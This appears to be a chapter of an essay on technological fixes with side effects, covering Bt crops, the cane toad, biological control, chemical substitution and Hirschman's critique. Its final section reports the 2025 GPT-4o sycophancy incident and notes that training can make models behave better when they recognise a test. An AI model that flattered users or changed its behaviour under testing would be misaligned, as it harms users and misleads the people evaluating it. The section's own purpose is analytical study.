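Bt crops have clearly done more good than harm so far. They reduced damage from pests that sprays could not reach, and Meng and colleagues credit them with cutting pesticide use on China's cotton by more than half, about 650,000 tonnes in total. Meng's group helped develop the Chinese varieties, so it has a stake in that figure. Most of the harm from resistance is lost benefit, as with antibiotics. An Indian farmer with resistant bollworms is in roughly the same position as cotton growers before 2002, apart from the higher price of seed.

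Bt crops have created two new harms. Mirid bugs damage crops whose growers gained nothing from Bt cotton, and insects that survive the toxin in a plant may also survive Bt sprays, which organic farmers rely on. The reduction in insecticide use far outweighs either harm, at least in China and Arizona. The effects in India are more contested. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, a study of one Indian district, found that cotton yields declined gradually between 2002 and 2017 but that pesticide costs did not rise, which contradicts claims that Bt cotton left farmers spraying more.

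Herbicide tolerance is a weaker case. It saved farmers labour and soil, and in its first decade it probably did more good than harm. But the trait is useful only with the herbicide, so whenever the herbicide becomes less effective, farmers turn to another. One of these, dicamba, has side effects that fall on people who did not choose it. Herbicide tolerance could still be better than what farmers would otherwise have sprayed, since some older herbicides were worse than glyphosate. The comparison is less favourable for dicamba, because it was already available and drifts more when farmers spray it later in the season over growing crops.

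Nobody has made glyphosate fully effective against Palmer amaranth again. Growers who have regained control of the weed rotate crops, sow cover crops that smother seedlings, and pull up survivors by hand before they set seed. Some fit their harvesters with machines that crush weed seeds before they reach the ground. These methods take labour and planning that herbicide-tolerant crops had saved farmers.

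## The cane toad and other imported natural enemies

Biological control is the use of one living thing to suppress another. Many pests and weeds do so much damage because they arrived from abroad without the predators, parasites and diseases that limited them at home, so scientists import one of those enemies. A successful one finds the pest by itself, multiplies as long as there is food, and costs almost nothing after release, whereas farmers have to buy Bt seed and weedkiller every year. But while a court can stop the spraying of dicamba by cancelling its approval, nobody can withdraw an animal that breeds in the wild. The period Collingridge described, when people can still easily change a technology, therefore ends soon after a living remedy is released.

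### Why Queensland brought in toads

The larvae of native beetles eat sugar cane roots in Queensland, Australia. The industry's research body, the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, had worked on the problem for decades, mainly with chemicals. Imported insects had just cleared much of the state of prickly pear, a cactus, and the historian Peter Griggs suspects that this success encouraged the Bureau to try an animal against the beetles, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*.

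The evidence for the cane toad came from Puerto Rico, where sugar growers had already imported it to control insect pests. At a conference there in 1932, Raquel Dexter presented a paper on using toads against cane beetles, and a Bureau scientist reported home that beetle numbers had apparently fallen. This was weak evidence, because beetle numbers also vary with the weather and Queensland's beetles were different species. The Bureau never checked whether toads would eat them, and nobody studied what toads might do to other Australian animals.

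The Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad* reports that on 1 June 1935 the Bureau's entomologist, Reginald Mungomery, and two colleagues collected 102 toads from lawns in suburban Honolulu. All but one survived the voyage. They laid eggs within days of reaching their pen near Cairns, and on 19 August Mungomery and his assistant released 2,400 toads in the surrounding district.

### Froggatt's objection

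Walter Froggatt, a prominent Australian entomologist, heard about the release from one of the Hawaiian scientists and objected in print in 1936. He wrote that the toad, "immune from enemies, omnivorous in its habits, and breeding all the year round", might become as great a pest as the rabbit or the cactus. He persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases.

The Bureau appealed to Queensland's agriculture minister, Frank Bulcock, who took the matter to the state premier. Newspapers in Brisbane and Sydney also supported the toad, and Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted the ban. Thousands more toads went out to cane farms in September 1936. Bulcock was still defending the toad in the press in 1938, according to the State Library of Queensland's *Toad army lands*.

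Neither Froggatt nor the Bureau had data, though a season of feeding trials with caged toads would have cost little. By then, toads were already loose around Cairns, so even a permanent ban might have come too late. According to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, the first survey of the toad's effects on Australian wildlife did not appear until 1975, forty years after the release.

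### Why the beetles survived

Toads hunt on the ground, but the adult beetles spend much of their time feeding in trees, and the larvae that do the damage live in the soil, out of reach. Young cane also gives toads little shade during the day.

Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) found in *A famous failure* that sugar production did not rise significantly after the toads were released. They suggest that toads may even have helped the beetles. Toads ate ants and poisoned monitor lizards, both of which prey on the beetles. Rodents, which also eat cane, can swallow toads without harm and became more common. Growers now control the beetles with insecticides. Unlike CFCs, antibiotics and Bt cotton, the cane toad never reduced the harm it was meant to control, so there is no benefit to set against the damage.

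### The spread of the toad and the animals it killed

Cane toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia, and the front in the north-west advances by an estimated 40 to 60 kilometres a year. Downie (2023) puts toad densities in the native range at 1 to 2% of those in Australia. The toad left most of its enemies behind, which is also how the prickly pear became a pest.

Imported natural enemies can evolve after their release. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* notes that toads in Hawaii are fairly sedentary, while those at the western front in Australia disperse much further, although the Australian toads descend from the Hawaiian ones. This is probably because the fastest toads reach new ground first and breed with one another there.

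Most of the damage comes from the toad's poison. Australia has no native toads, so its predators have not evolved a defence against the toxin, which can stop the heart within minutes. Yellow-spotted monitors, lizards up to two metres long, decline by more than 90% after toads arrive. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 45 sites, some occupied by toads for up to 80 years, and found no sign that these monitors had recovered at most of the invaded sites. Numbers of the lace monitor, a related lizard on the east coast, hardly changed. Pettit and colleagues suggest this is because lace monitors have more small mammals to eat.

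The effects on freshwater crocodiles are similarly mixed. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) cite declines of 65 to 77% in some rivers and no declines in others, mainly those where crocodiles seldom hunt on land.

The northern quoll, a marsupial predator that weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, has disappeared from many places and is now officially Endangered. Its decline began before toads arrived, because of land clearing, fire, grazing and feral cats. *Population genomics of a predatory mammal reveals patterns of decline* (von Takach, Ranjard and colleagues, 2022) examined DNA from 352 quolls across 3,220 kilometres and found severe losses of genetic diversity where populations had shrunk, with toads making the losses worse. The best evidence that toads contributed to the decline comes from the Pilbara,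 a region of Western Australia they have not reached. According to *Movement ecology of an endangered mesopredator in a mining landscape*, the quoll's range has contracted relatively little there, even though all its other threats are present.

### Vedalia and Cactoblastis

The vedalia beetle, a ladybird, saved California's citrus trees from the cottony cushion scale, though DDT later killed the beetle in some orchards. In 1888 the US Department of Agriculture sent the entomologist Albert Koebele to Australia to look for the scale's natural enemies. His first 129 vedalia beetles reached Los Angeles that winter. By the end of 1889 the scale had almost vanished from many orchards, and Los Angeles County's orange shipments rose from 700 to 2,000 railway carloads in a year.

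Nobody tested vedalia's diet before releasing it in California. The growers were lucky, because it eats little except cottony cushion scale and its close relatives. When the same scale began to damage native plants in the Galápagos Islands, scientists spent several years testing whether vedalia would attack local insects before releasing it in 2002. Follow-up surveys found much less scale and no harm to other species.

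*Cactoblastis cactorum* is an Argentine moth whose larvae tunnel through prickly pear and let in rot. By the mid-1920s the cactus had overrun about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. After tests showed that the larvae would not live on crops, scientists released the moth in 1926. Within about seven years it had destroyed most of the dense stands. It has done no comparable harm to other Australian plants because Australia has no native cacti.

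In 1957 officials released the cactus moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, where the cacti that troubled farmers were native. It spread, and in 1989 biologists found it in the Florida Keys, where it attacked the rare semaphore cactus. It may have flown there or arrived in imported nursery plants. It has since moved along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts towards Mexico, which has dozens of native prickly pears and farmers who sell their pads and fruit. Mexico eliminated two outbreaks on islands off Yucatán, but the mainland population in the United States is still a threat. The moth's diet was the same in Queensland and Florida, so a finding that an agent is safe holds only for the region where scientists tested it, and insects can spread beyond that region.

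### Testing what an agent will eat

Host-specificity testing is meant to show, before release, which species an agent can live on. The entomologist A. J. Wapshere set out the standard approach for weeds in 1974. Scientists start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards, from the same genus to the same tribe, family and order, until they reach plants on which the agent cannot survive. They also test crops, rare native species, and unrelated plants with similar chemistry.

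The tests usually run from the harshest to the most realistic:

1. In a no-choice test, newly hatched larvae get only the test plant, so they must eat it or starve. Most plants on the list drop out here.
2. If some larvae reach adulthood, scientists rear further generations on that plant to see whether a population could sustain itself.
3. In a choice test, adults can lay eggs on the weed or on the test plant.
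4. In an open-field test, usually in the agent's home country, the adults are free to leave.

An agent imported to control a weed normally fails testing if it can sustain a population on a crop or a native plant. In the United States, a panel from several federal agencies reviews the test results and advises the Department of Agriculture, which decides whether to issue a permit. Regulators may accept a little feeding on a native plant if the weed threatens that plant more.

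No-choice tests can reject a safe agent, because starving larvae will eat things they would ignore outdoors. They can also miss a rare survivor. If 50 larvae all die on a plant, the highest true survival rate *p* that would still produce this result 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.058$$

A test can therefore give a clean result even when nearly 6% of larvae would survive, which is one reason to test many larvae over several generations. Still, the relatedness rule predicts well. Robert Pemberton's *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control* (2000) examined 117 agents established in the United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen used native plants, 41 species in total, and only one of the 117 used a plant unrelated to its target.

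The cane toad would have failed any test of its diet, since it eats almost anything that fits in its mouth. But it did most of its damage by poisoning predators that ate it, and finding this in advance would also have required offering the toad to Australian predators.

### How often agents harm other species

*What magnitude are observed non-target impacts from weed biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) reviews 512 agents released against weeds. More than 99% had no known significant effect on other plants. The paper records 43 agents attacking 140 other plant species, but classes about 92% of the effects as minimal or minor. The worst harm came from *Cactoblastis* and from *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a weevil that North American scientists released against imported thistles from the late 1960s. Some of the 512 agents never became established, so the rate of significant harm among those that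 did is a little higher.

Scientists tested the weevil before its release and knew that it could develop on native thistles, but few people then thought native thistles worth protecting. The weevil later cut seed production sharply in some of them. Suckling and Sforza conclude that regulators would approve neither agent today. This seems right, but the change in values matters as much as better testing.

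Agents released against insects have a less certain record. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity since 1985*, describe a move towards agents that attack a single genus or species. Some older programmes used very unselective agents. From 1906 American scientists released *Compsilura concinnata*, a parasitic fly that attacks well over a hundred other species, against the spongy moth. Researchers did not measure the heavy losses it causes among native giant silk moths until the 1990s. These are some of the largest and most beautiful moths in North America, so losses among small, drab insects could easily have gone unnoticed. Native insects are also so numerous and so hard to rear that scientists can test only a few.

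Both reviews cover only insects and mites, so they leave out the worst cases. On the Pacific island of Moorea, officials released a predatory snail in 1977 to control the giant African snail. Within about a decade it had nearly wiped out the island's seven species of *Partula* tree snail. Counting only direct attacks also misses indirect harm. Gall flies released against knapweed in the western United States stayed on their target but did not control it, and deer mice, which carry hantavirus, ate the abundant larvae and multiplied. The low rate for weed agents is good evidence for releasing carefully tested specialist insects, but not for releasing predators with broad diets.

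### Teaching predators to avoid toads

Since nobody has found a way to remove toads across Australia, most work now aims to help native animals live with them. A predator usually dies if the first toad it eats is large, but if that toad is small, the predator gets sick and learns to avoid toads. Researchers can teach predators this by releasing young toads just ahead of the invasion or by offering toad meat that causes nausea.

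Ward-Fear's team released about 200,000 cane toad eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of seven sites in north-western Australia, according to Scientific American. Monitor lizard populations at untreated sites fell by up to 94%, while those at treated sites ended at 35% to 140% of their earlier level (Scimex's *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*).

Ward-Fear and colleagues set out 2,395 toad carcasses for crocodiles in four gorge systems, after removing the poison glands and injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The share of baits eaten fell from 92% on the first night to 51% on the fifth. At one isolated set of pools, crocodiles on the fifth night still took 76% of the chicken baits but only 26% of the toad baits, so they were not leaving the toads simply because they were full.

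The table shows how many crocodiles rangers and researchers found dead at two nearby sites, and what percentage of the estimated local population they made up. Toads arrived in 2019, and the baiting took place in late 2021.

| | Danggu, baited | Roundwater, not baited |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no count |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after the baiting | 8 (40%) |
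| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report an immediate 95% drop in deaths at Danggu, but that figure compares the weeks after baiting with all of 2020. Only nine crocodiles died there in 2021 before the baiting ended, so deaths may already have been falling, perhaps because the crocodiles most inclined to eat toads were dead. Deaths in 2022, counted over a full season, were about two-thirds below the 2019 and 2020 levels. Roundwater had only 22 crocodiles and was the only unbaited site, because the researchers thought it wrong to leave more animals unprotected. Baiting probably reduces deaths, but by how much is uncertain. It also has to continue for several years, since crocodiles forget and untrained ones move in.

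### Islands, dry land and edited tadpoles

In 2003 the Northern Territory government moved quolls to two toad-free islands to protect them from cane toads. The island populations had kept most of their genetic diversity 16 years later. But *The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) found that quolls from one of the islands, which has no cats or dingoes, no longer avoided the smell of either predator after only 13 generations. Rescued quolls may therefore be easy prey if they return to the mainland.

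Western Australia hopes to keep toads out of the Pilbara with a 150-kilometre containment zone between the coast and the Great Sandy Desert. Toads can cross this dry country only if they find water at cattle stations, so the plan is to replace open dams and leaking troughs with water sources that toads cannot use. The Government of Western Australia's *Bold bid to stop southward advance of cane toads to the Pilbara* says the zone could protect 27 million hectares. Eco Voice's *Eradication would cost billions* reports a researcher's view that containment is far cheaper than eradication and that eradication is unlikely to succeed.

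Gene editing could reduce toad numbers directly. Toad tadpoles eat newly laid toad eggs, and in field studies over 99% of eggs laid in ponds that already held tadpoles died. The biologist Rick Shine's team has disabled a gene that tadpoles need to turn into toads. *Peter Pans*, a page on the team's site Cane Toads in Oz, reports that these tadpoles keep growing, eat about four times as many eggs as normal ones, and prefer toad eggs to those of native frogs. Few native fish and frogs tried to eat the edited tadpoles, and those that did were unharmed.

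The edited tadpoles never mature, so they cannot breed or spread the change. This makes them much safer than the original toads, but somebody has to produce a new supply for every pond. Australia's gene technology regulator does not class animals with a disabled gene as genetically modified organisms, according to Cane Toads in Oz's *Genetic Methods*, so many of the precautions are left to the team. Before any release in the wild, the team plans trials in large outdoor enclosures with native fish, turtles and insects. The first releases would probably be in isolated artificial ponds or on small islands, and the team expects to be able to remove the tadpoles afterwards, since they swim readily into baited traps.

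## What the historical cases share and where they differ

Of the six fixes, only the cane toad did nothing to reduce the harm it was meant to address. The other five worked, although the HFC-23 credits may have achieved very little, and four of those five probably did more good than harm overall.

| | Did the target harm fall? | How did the new harm arise? | Who foresaw it? | Net effect | What repaired it? |
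|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerants | Yes | CFCs reached the ozone layer, HFCs trap heat, and the main HFO turns into TFA | For CFCs, nobody before 1974; for TFA, chemists by 1995 | Very good for the substitutes that replaced CFCs, uncertain for HFOs | Treaties on CFCs and HFCs; nothing yet for TFA |
| HFC-23 credits | Perhaps slightly | Plants earned more if they made more waste | Critics by 2005, and the officials who set the caps | Roughly neutral for the climate, and expensive | Buyers' bans and orders to destroy the gas, with doubtful compliance |
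| Catalytic converters | Yes, by over 90%, with help from better engines | Side reactions on the metal, and a new petrol additive | John Moran of the EPA, in 1974 | Clearly good | Low-sulphur petrol and state bans on MTBE |
| Antibiotics | Yes | Resistant bacteria outbred the others | Fleming, in 1945 | Clearly good | Drug combinations for tuberculosis; partial remedies elsewhere |
| Bt and herbicide-tolerant crops | Yes, until pests and weeds became resistant | Resistance, pests that the toxin misses, and drifting dicamba | Entomologists and weed scientists, from the start | Good for Bt crops, less clear for herbicide tolerance | Refuges, where farmers planted them; little for weeds |
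| Cane toad | No | Native predators ate a poisonous animal | Froggatt, in part, a year after the release | Clearly bad | Nothing on a large scale |

The table shows little relationship between whether people foresaw a harm and the fix's net effect. Fleming described resistance before most doctors had prescribed penicillin, and antibiotics are still among the most beneficial fixes in history. How the harm arose is a better guide to whether anyone could have prevented it.

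### Five ways a fix can cause harm

Some substitutes share the property that made the original harmful. HFCs absorb infrared radiation much as CFCs do, and bisphenol S may act on the same hormones as BPA. This ought to be the easiest problem to catch, because chemists who know why the old substance was harmful know what to test for in the new one.

Other fixes move the harm to something nobody is measuring. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, warn that this can happen when toxicologists test a substitute only for the hazard that ruled out the original. In the late 1990s, companies began replacing solvents that were known or suspected to cause cancer with 1-bromopropane. Reports of severe nerve damage in workers began to appear within months, according to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*. The same thing happened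 more slowly with HFOs, because the rules for car refrigerants covered warming but not TFA.

Antibiotics, Bt crops and glyphosate select for whatever they fail to kill. A trial before release will usually miss this, because resistant organisms are still rare and the remedy works. But researchers can predict it by calculation, as they did with the refuge models. The mirid bug case is similar, except that the survivors belong to a different species from the target pest.

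A payment can reward the harm it is meant to reduce. With the HFC-23 credits, anyone who compared the price of a credit with the cost of burning the gas could see the problem, though no laboratory test would have helped to find it.

After their release, the cane toad and the cactus moth bred and spread without any further human decision, so the harm kept growing after people had recognised it. Every other remedy in the table needs somebody to go on making, buying or prescribing it.

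### Why warnings changed so little

The ozone hole took scientists by surprise, but critics warned early of most of the other harms. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to precaution to vested interests that would bear the short-term costs, and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is doing harm. The first explanation fits the HFC-23 credits, and the second fits the CFC debate of the late 1970s.

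Neither reason explains the case of antibiotics, where almost everyone accepted the warning but each patient still gained from taking the drug. Timing also mattered, as Froggatt's objection appeared after the toads had been released, and criticism of the HFC-23 credits was published after the CDM had adopted its rules.

The EPA researchers' warning about sulphuric acid got the quickest official response, although it turned out to be exaggerated. People remember Froggatt because he was right, but other worried entomologists presumably made predictions that proved wrong.

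American regulators handled one such warning well in the 1970s. Nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing nitrosamines in the body, and there was talk of a ban. But nitrites also suppress the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the Department of Agriculture decided in 1978 to require less nitrite, along with a form of vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks nitrosamines from forming. Within a year of the start of the department's monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines. It probably helped that the regulators had to consider cancer and botulism together, and that an additive could reduce one risk without raising the other.

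### How often fixes backfire

Nobody knows how often substitutes cause new harms. Researchers have collected many examples of regrettable substitution, but these do not give a rate because they leave out the replacements that caused no concern. Dosunmu and colleagues, for example, list five groups of chemicals whose replacements did cause concern.

Even a careful historian would have trouble estimating the rate from famous cases. Let *b* be the share of all fixes that backfire badly, *f* the chance that somebody writes about a failure, and *s* the chance that somebody writes about a success. Then

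$$\text{share of failures in the written record} = \frac{bf}{bf + (1-b)s}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that writers cover 90% of failures and 2% of successes. Failures would then make up 70% of the cases covered if 5% of fixes backfire, and 95% if 30% do. A reader would conclude in both situations that fixes usually backfire, although the actual rate is six times as high in the second.

Two of the fields in the table have something closer to a full count. Fewer than 1% of the 512 insects and mites released against weeds did known significant harm to other plants, while pests evolved practical resistance in 26 of 73 monitored cases of Bt crops, or 36%. These figures measure different things, since resistance mostly takes away a benefit, while an insect or mite that attacks other plants does new damage. But they suggest that a single rate for "technological fixes" would mean little. Resistance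 is an expected result of heavy use, whereas insects that specialists have tested for years rarely behave unexpectedly.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because a substitute that nobody tests cannot be counted as a failure. The EU requires registration of a chemical only when a company makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* points out that several replacements for one banned chemical may each fall below that threshold. Even at one to ten tonnes a year, Dosunmu and colleagues note, a chemical may have no data on long-term toxicity. The use of bisphenol S and bisphenol F grew substantially despite such gaps, and shoppers can't tell whether a substitute is safer. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that "BPA-free" labels need no regulatory approval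 and that the substitutes may be no safer.

### Scoring one substitution: flame retardants

Manufacturers add flame retardants to sofa foam, electronics and building materials. From the 1970s many used polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs), which proved toxic, slow to break down and prone to build up in the body. As regulators banned PBDEs or negotiated their phase-out from 2004 onwards, manufacturers turned to organophosphates, which they presumed would not last as long in the environment.

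Blum, Behl and colleagues (2019), in *Organophosphate Ester Flame Retardants*, reviewed measurements of both families.

| | PBDEs | Organophosphates |
|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes water (nanograms per litre) | 0.05 to 0.25 | 10 to 100 |
| Great Lakes sediment (nanograms per gram) | 0.5 to 6.7 for nine PBDEs together; from under 4 to over 240 for one other | about 0.5 to 50 |
| Indoor air | 100 to 600 picograms per cubic metre | At least ten times as much |
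| Time for half to leave the body | Weeks to years | Hours to days |

The presumption was wrong about water, where organophosphates reached at least 40 times the concentration of PBDEs. Organophosphates dissolve more easily, so rain washes them out of the air and rivers carry them away. They have also reached higher levels than PBDEs in Arctic air and sediment.

It is harder to say whether people are worse off. The body clears organophosphates quickly, but people keep taking in more from dust, air and food. In laboratory tests on cells and similar systems, the two families seem about equally likely to harm a developing nervous system. Blum and colleagues conclude that current levels of exposure raise health concerns. Blum directs an institute that campaigns to avoid whole classes of chemicals, so she is not neutral, though the water measurements don't depend on her opinion. Overall, the switch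 appears not to have delivered the improvement people expected, and it may have made things worse.

Some manufacturers have now used several substitutes in succession. *From Buildings to the Environment* describes how the organophosphate TCPP replaced brominated flame retardants and later TCEP, another organophosphate, and is now a concern itself.

In 2013 California changed its fire test for furniture so that makers could pass it with fabrics that are harder to ignite and a barrier layer over the foam. This removed the reason for adding flame retardants, which no substitute chemical could do. The environmental news site Mongabay reports a study in which levels of flame retardants halved in about 1.4 years among people who replaced their old furniture, compared with 2.6 to 5.2 years among people who kept it. People who buy new furniture may differ in other ways, and the rule's net effect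 also depends on how many fires the new furniture prevents.

### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people believe stories of backfiring reforms far too readily. In his 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, which he later developed into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he identified three standard arguments against reform. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, the futility thesis is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier achievement. He thought the perversity thesis especially useful to opponents who dare not attack a popular aim. They can praise the aim of relieving poverty, for instance, and then argue that relief creates more poor people.

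In the early nineteenth century, English critics of the Poor Laws, the country's system of public relief, argued that relief increased the poverty it was meant to reduce. Parliament acted on this argument in 1834 by making the workhouse the only form of help, with conditions harsh enough to deter anyone who could avoid it. The system's cruelty provoked riots and discredited the critics' argument for decades. The argument returned almost unchanged in *Losing Ground*, Charles Murray's 1984 attack on American welfare. As the 1834 reform shows, a government can do serious damage by acting on a warning about side effects.

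Hirschman also checked one case himself, a 1936 land reform in Colombia. Most local accounts held that it had hurt the tenants it was meant to help, because landowners evicted them to keep the land. He went through the historical record and found that the law had several useful results.

He gave reasons to expect true perversity to be rare. People overlook welcome side effects, which create no problem to solve, and policies with hardly any side effects. When a side effect does work against a policy's aim, some of the benefit usually remains. Seat belts may make a few drivers careless, but they are very unlikely to increase deaths. Governments also make most policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice and correct mistakes.

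The six cases support his view better than one might expect. The catalytic converter helped end leaded petrol, a welcome side effect of the kind he meant. Even among fixes that became known for their side effects, few made the target harm worse. The Russian HFC-23 projects did, and the toads may have, if they helped the beetles by killing monitor lizards. In the other cases, the new harm was of a different kind, or it reduced the fix's benefit but left it large.

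However, an argument popular with opponents of reform can still be right about a particular reform. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but did not count how often. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) similarly concludes that evidence sometimes supports these objections but that many are speculative. Hirschman's point about correction also depends on the kind of fix. A parliament can repeal a law and carmakers bring out new models every year, but nobody can withdraw an established animal species or an acid in the groundwater in the same way.

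### Alarms that critics called false

If warnings about new hazards were usually mistaken, people could reasonably ignore them. Hansen and Tickner tested this for the European Environment Agency by collecting 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the supposed risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that it did not exist. Their list sorts the cases as follows:

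| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or in dispute | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting on one risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were a 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did not return on a large scale.

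Four is a low estimate, partly because the definition excludes alarms that no regulator acted on. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is counted among the 11 for that reason. Some of the 32 uncertain cases may also prove to be false alarms, and if all of them did, the total would rise to 36. Hansen and Tickner admit that their sorting is partly subjective.

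The result is still impressive because the cases came from critics of regulation, who had every reason to choose their best examples. Nearly a third of those examples turned out to be real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer.

Hansen and Tickner meant their finding as an argument for acting early against suspected hazards, and it applies equally to hazards that come from the remedy. Anyone who takes the 1974 warning about CFCs seriously should also take the 1995 papers on TFA seriously. This is compatible with Hirschman's view, since people can adopt a fix and still investigate complaints about it.

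### What went with the worst harm

Fixes did the most damage where people used them widely before testing them for side effects. The swine flu campaign shows why size matters. After a new strain infected soldiers at an American army camp, killing one, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people had the injection. The epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, appeared in one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million of everybody else. No ordinary trial would have found this. With 5,000 volunteers and a risk of one in 100,000, the chance of seeing even one case is

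$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{5000} \approx 5\%$$

Vaccinating a million people first would probably have produced five to ten cases, where fewer than one was normal. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials reasonably feared that distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, when about three-quarters of the doses were still unused as mass outbreaks began. Almost every fix is introduced under the same urgency.

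A repair can achieve less when the remedy or its by-products persist. Low-sulphur petrol cut the acid from catalytic converters, but no ban will remove the TFA or the cane toads already in the environment. Persistence does not make harm more likely, since the vedalia beetle settled permanently in California and did only good there, but it does remove the chance to correct a mistake.

The evidence is strongest for the danger of using a single remedy everywhere. Pink bollworms became widely resistant only where refuges were scarce, and weeds also became resistant where farmers used only glyphosate. Relying on one remedy also makes it harder to abandon, as the third approval of dicamba suggests.

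Harm also lasted longest where nobody had the job of looking for it. Nobody surveyed the toads' effects on wildlife for forty years, and reported HFC-23 emissions diverged from measured emissions soon after the credits and their required paperwork ended. According to Hansen and Tickner, one reason agencies prefer not to look is that once they acknowledge a harm, the public expects them to act and may ask why they did not act sooner. Converters are the exception among the six cases, because the EPA employed researchers who looked for problems. Even so, the remedy, low-sulphur petrol, took decades to become standard.

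## Retraining AI models to remove bad behaviour

When developers find that an AI model flatters people, lies or cheats, they usually retrain it with a reward signal, examples of better answers or a written rule until the fault appears less often. If the result is worse, they can restore the old version, whereas the introduction of the cane toad could not be reversed. But developers judge a retrained model by testing it, and retraining can improve its behaviour in tests more than its behaviour elsewhere.

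In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but ordinary training can unintentionally lead an AI model to behave better when it recognises a test.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing people over honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could harm people's mental health or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

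ChatGPT became more flattering partly because of a remedy for bad answers. Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI added these ratings to its reward signals because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the ratings and other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

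A simple example shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays exactly the same. Suppose the reward is a weighted average, where *w* is the weight on user ratings:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w) \times \text{main score} + w \times \text{user rating}$$

The scores here are invented, because OpenAI's accounts give no weights.

| | Main score | User rating | Reward at *w* = 0 | Reward at *w* = 0.2 | Reward at *w* = 0.4 |
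|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once *w*, the weight on signals that favour flattery, passes one third, and training then makes the model more flattering. Two new signals that both favour flattery, each with a weight of 0.2, would look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would give the flattering answer the higher score. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

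Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. In an A/B test, where a small share of users try the new version, people liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

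The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. Engineers prefer a held-out test, one they never use in training, because training on a test can make its result misleading. The A/B test was not itself used in training, but it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to give answers users liked. The only warning came from the expert testers, who applied a different standard.

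An update that made GPT‑4o flatter people reached all ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The repair took days because the old model still existed, whereas replacing CFCs took decades. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so a great many people could still have received the flattering answers.

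The rollback removed the faulty model but not the cause of the fault. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give expert testers' judgement more weight, and to block releases over problems such as deception even when user data look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and suggests using them only to assess models. It also quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. Keeping the ratings out of training would sacrifice a useful signal, since they do identify real failures, but it would preserve them as an independent check.

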